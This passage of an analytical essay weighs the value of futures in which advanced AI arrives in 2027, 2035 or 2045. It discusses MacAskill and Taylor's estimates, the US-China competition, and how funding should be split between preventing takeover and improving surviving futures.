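MacAskill and Taylor call several of their numbers "illegible guesses". Before the exercise, they thought later futures would probably be better, because an early arrival seemed so chaotic. Afterwards they found this far from obvious, and they say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked 2027 first. They think the main lesson is that funders should take V into account at all.

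A small change in Taylor's figures would reverse the order. If she had set each of her four 2035 figures about 6.5% lower, for example at 75% instead of 80% and 51% instead of 55%, the 2035 and 2027 futures would have been equally valuable. Someone guessing at such probabilities could hardly tell 51% from 55%.

The estimate also depends on counting only near-best futures. For someone satisfied with any world without a global dictator or lasting catastrophe, whatever people there came to value, only the top two rows of the table matter. The 2035 future is then worth only 4% to 6% more than the 2027 one and 8% to 10% more than the 2045 one, so that person can largely ignore differences in V when choosing a date.

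Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) argues against being satisfied with today's society minus its worst problems, which is how many people imagine utopia. It suggests that the gap between the present and that utopia might be very small compared with the gap between that utopia and the best futures people could achieve. This is a claim about what is valuable, so a funder can reject it without making a mistake about AI.

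### The dispute over China

Much of the lower value given to the 2045 future comes from the premises that China will gain ground on the United States and that Chinese dominance would make the future worse. MacAskill puts the chance that the United States beats China to advanced AI at 95% if it arrives in 2027, 80% in 2035 and 50% in 2045.

Forethought gives some reasons to expect the United States to lose its lead. The United States currently controls the supply of advanced chips, but with more time China could learn to make its own. If a later takeoff has to wait for chip factories, China may also benefit from being better at expanding industrial production. One reader complained that Forethought had left this major premise almost completely unexplained, and wondered whether it thought America had simply been lucky.

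AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* supports part of this. It estimates that the United States had about 75% of the world's chips suitable for developing advanced AI in 2024 and China about 15%, and it expects little change through 2027. China might make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if America enforces its export controls poorly, or not until the late 2030s if it enforces them strictly. AI Futures Project therefore expects America to lead if AI arrives in 2027 or 2028 but thinks China would be in a strong position in the 2030s.

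Policy could matter as much as the date AI arrives. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* describes one future in which democracies have a commanding lead by 2028 and another in which China is close to the frontier. According to Anthropic, the outcome depends on whether the United States tightens controls on chips and stops Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones. Anthropic competes with those companies, so it has a commercial interest in these restrictions.

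Recent reports differ on how far Chinese AI models trail American ones. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned newspaper China Daily, reported that the performance gap between the two countries' top models had shrunk to around 3%, the smallest on record. In November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. Both could be right, because a model can score only 3% lower on a test and still be many months behind, especially if the leading models are close to the maximum score.

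Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts China's lag at several months or more. It adds that Chinese policymakers mainly want to use AI throughout the economy, in areas such as manufacturing and health care, rather than to build human-level AI. If that continues, China may be less likely to build it first, though cheap factories and abundant power would still help if its priorities changed. We can infer very little about 2045 from a gap of months in 2026.

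People also disagree about whether Chinese dominance would lower V. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be*, a forum post about the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), tentatively predicts fairly high average welfare. But it expects the party to keep power concentrated, leaving less room for the moral disagreement and experimentation that could lead to a much better future. The post attributes this to China's system of government rather than its culture, and cites democratic Taiwan as a contrast.

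Some commenters objected that the post treats the party's present values as permanent, even though the outlook of China's leaders has changed greatly several times in the past century. One argued that a nominally communist party might share the wealth from AI more equally than American company owners would. The post's author replied that the state might neglect people once it no longer needed their labour, unless they had political power. Another commenter doubted that Western democracy would survive advanced AI either, and slightly preferred a Chinese-led future.

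*China won't win the AI race*, a 2026 post, argues that leaders preoccupied with keeping power might be more willing to stop an AI they couldn't control. It cites Chinese court rulings that protect workers from being replaced by AI, and China's refusal of some advanced American chips, as signs that the government will put other priorities ahead of speed. The post also acknowledges that officials in an authoritarian system may hide problems, as Soviet officials did at Chernobyl. A reader discussing *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* similarly argued that censorship could keep the world from learning about accidents and reckless decisions.

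These arguments about stopping dangerous AI concern P rather than V. If China were more likely to prevent takeover, the case for aiming trajectory work at scenarios where AI arrives later would be stronger, even if the future under Chinese leadership were worse.

Both authors already allow for the possibility that Americans would abuse a decisive lead, but they vary the risk of extreme concentration of power by date only under American leadership, and keep it at about 50% under Chinese leadership. If the risk under Chinese leadership fell to 30% by 2045, perhaps because China's politics had changed or a slower takeoff had made power harder to seize, Taylor's chance of avoiding extreme concentration would rise from 75% to about 83%. That is higher than her 2035 figure of 80%, although the same correction would raise the 2035 figure too. Someone who thinks 50% is too low for a one-party state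 would lower her figures instead.

The drop in value between 2035 and 2045 depends more on China in MacAskill's estimates than in Taylor's. If China's position stopped improving after 2035, and the figures for values therefore stayed at their 2035 levels, MacAskill's value for 2045 would rise from 0.042 to about 0.064, close to his 0.068 for 2035. Taylor's would rise from 0.157 to about 0.20, still well below her 0.275 for 2035. She also worries that by 2045 AI-generated ideas might have changed people's values in ways they wouldn't endorse, which could happen whoever was ahead.

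Rejecting the premise about China makes scenarios where AI arrives later more valuable, so work aimed at 2027 has to achieve more to justify its funding.

### How much effort should go to better futures

A funder's best target date therefore depends partly on how much she wants to spend on improving the future rather than preventing takeover. *Introducing Better Futures* gives an example in which humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and, if it does, can expect a future worth 10% of the best one. Removing all the risk would gain 2% of the best future's value (20% × 0.1), while making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 72% (80% × 0.9). Raising the expected value of surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk.

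The 36-fold difference measures how much there is to gain, not how much a dollar would achieve. A researcher can test whether a method catches deceptive AI, but nobody knows how to make the future perfect. Forethought regards tractability as the weakest part of the case for better futures. Many of the most obvious steps, such as rules for sharing resources in space, would need international agreement. People might oppose others, such as giving rights to AI systems. Some problems will arise only after AI can do much of the work on them, so today's efforts may be irrelevant by then.

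Neglectedness is a better argument, and it also affects the choice of date. The American government values preventing one death at around $10 million. At that price, reducing the risk of a catastrophe that would kill everyone in the country by a tenth of a percentage point is worth over $1 trillion to Americans. As the danger becomes more obvious, some of that willingness to pay could turn into spending on survival. People have no comparable hidden demand for using resources outside the solar system well. By 2045, work against takeover could be crowded while much of the work on better futures is still neglected.

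New fields also take time to develop, and AI safety and AI governance both took many years. Forethought thinks work on the most neglected parts of better futures looks comparatively stronger if human-level AI is at least three years away.

In his reply to Ord, Greenblatt said he found this the most sympathetic counterargument to favouring early arrival. It holds only if a high fraction of effort should go to better futures and such work has more leverage if AI arrives later. He didn't accept either claim at the time but was very uncertain about both. If only the second is true, most work should still focus on early arrival, but a funder making a grant for better futures would have reason to aim it at later arrival.
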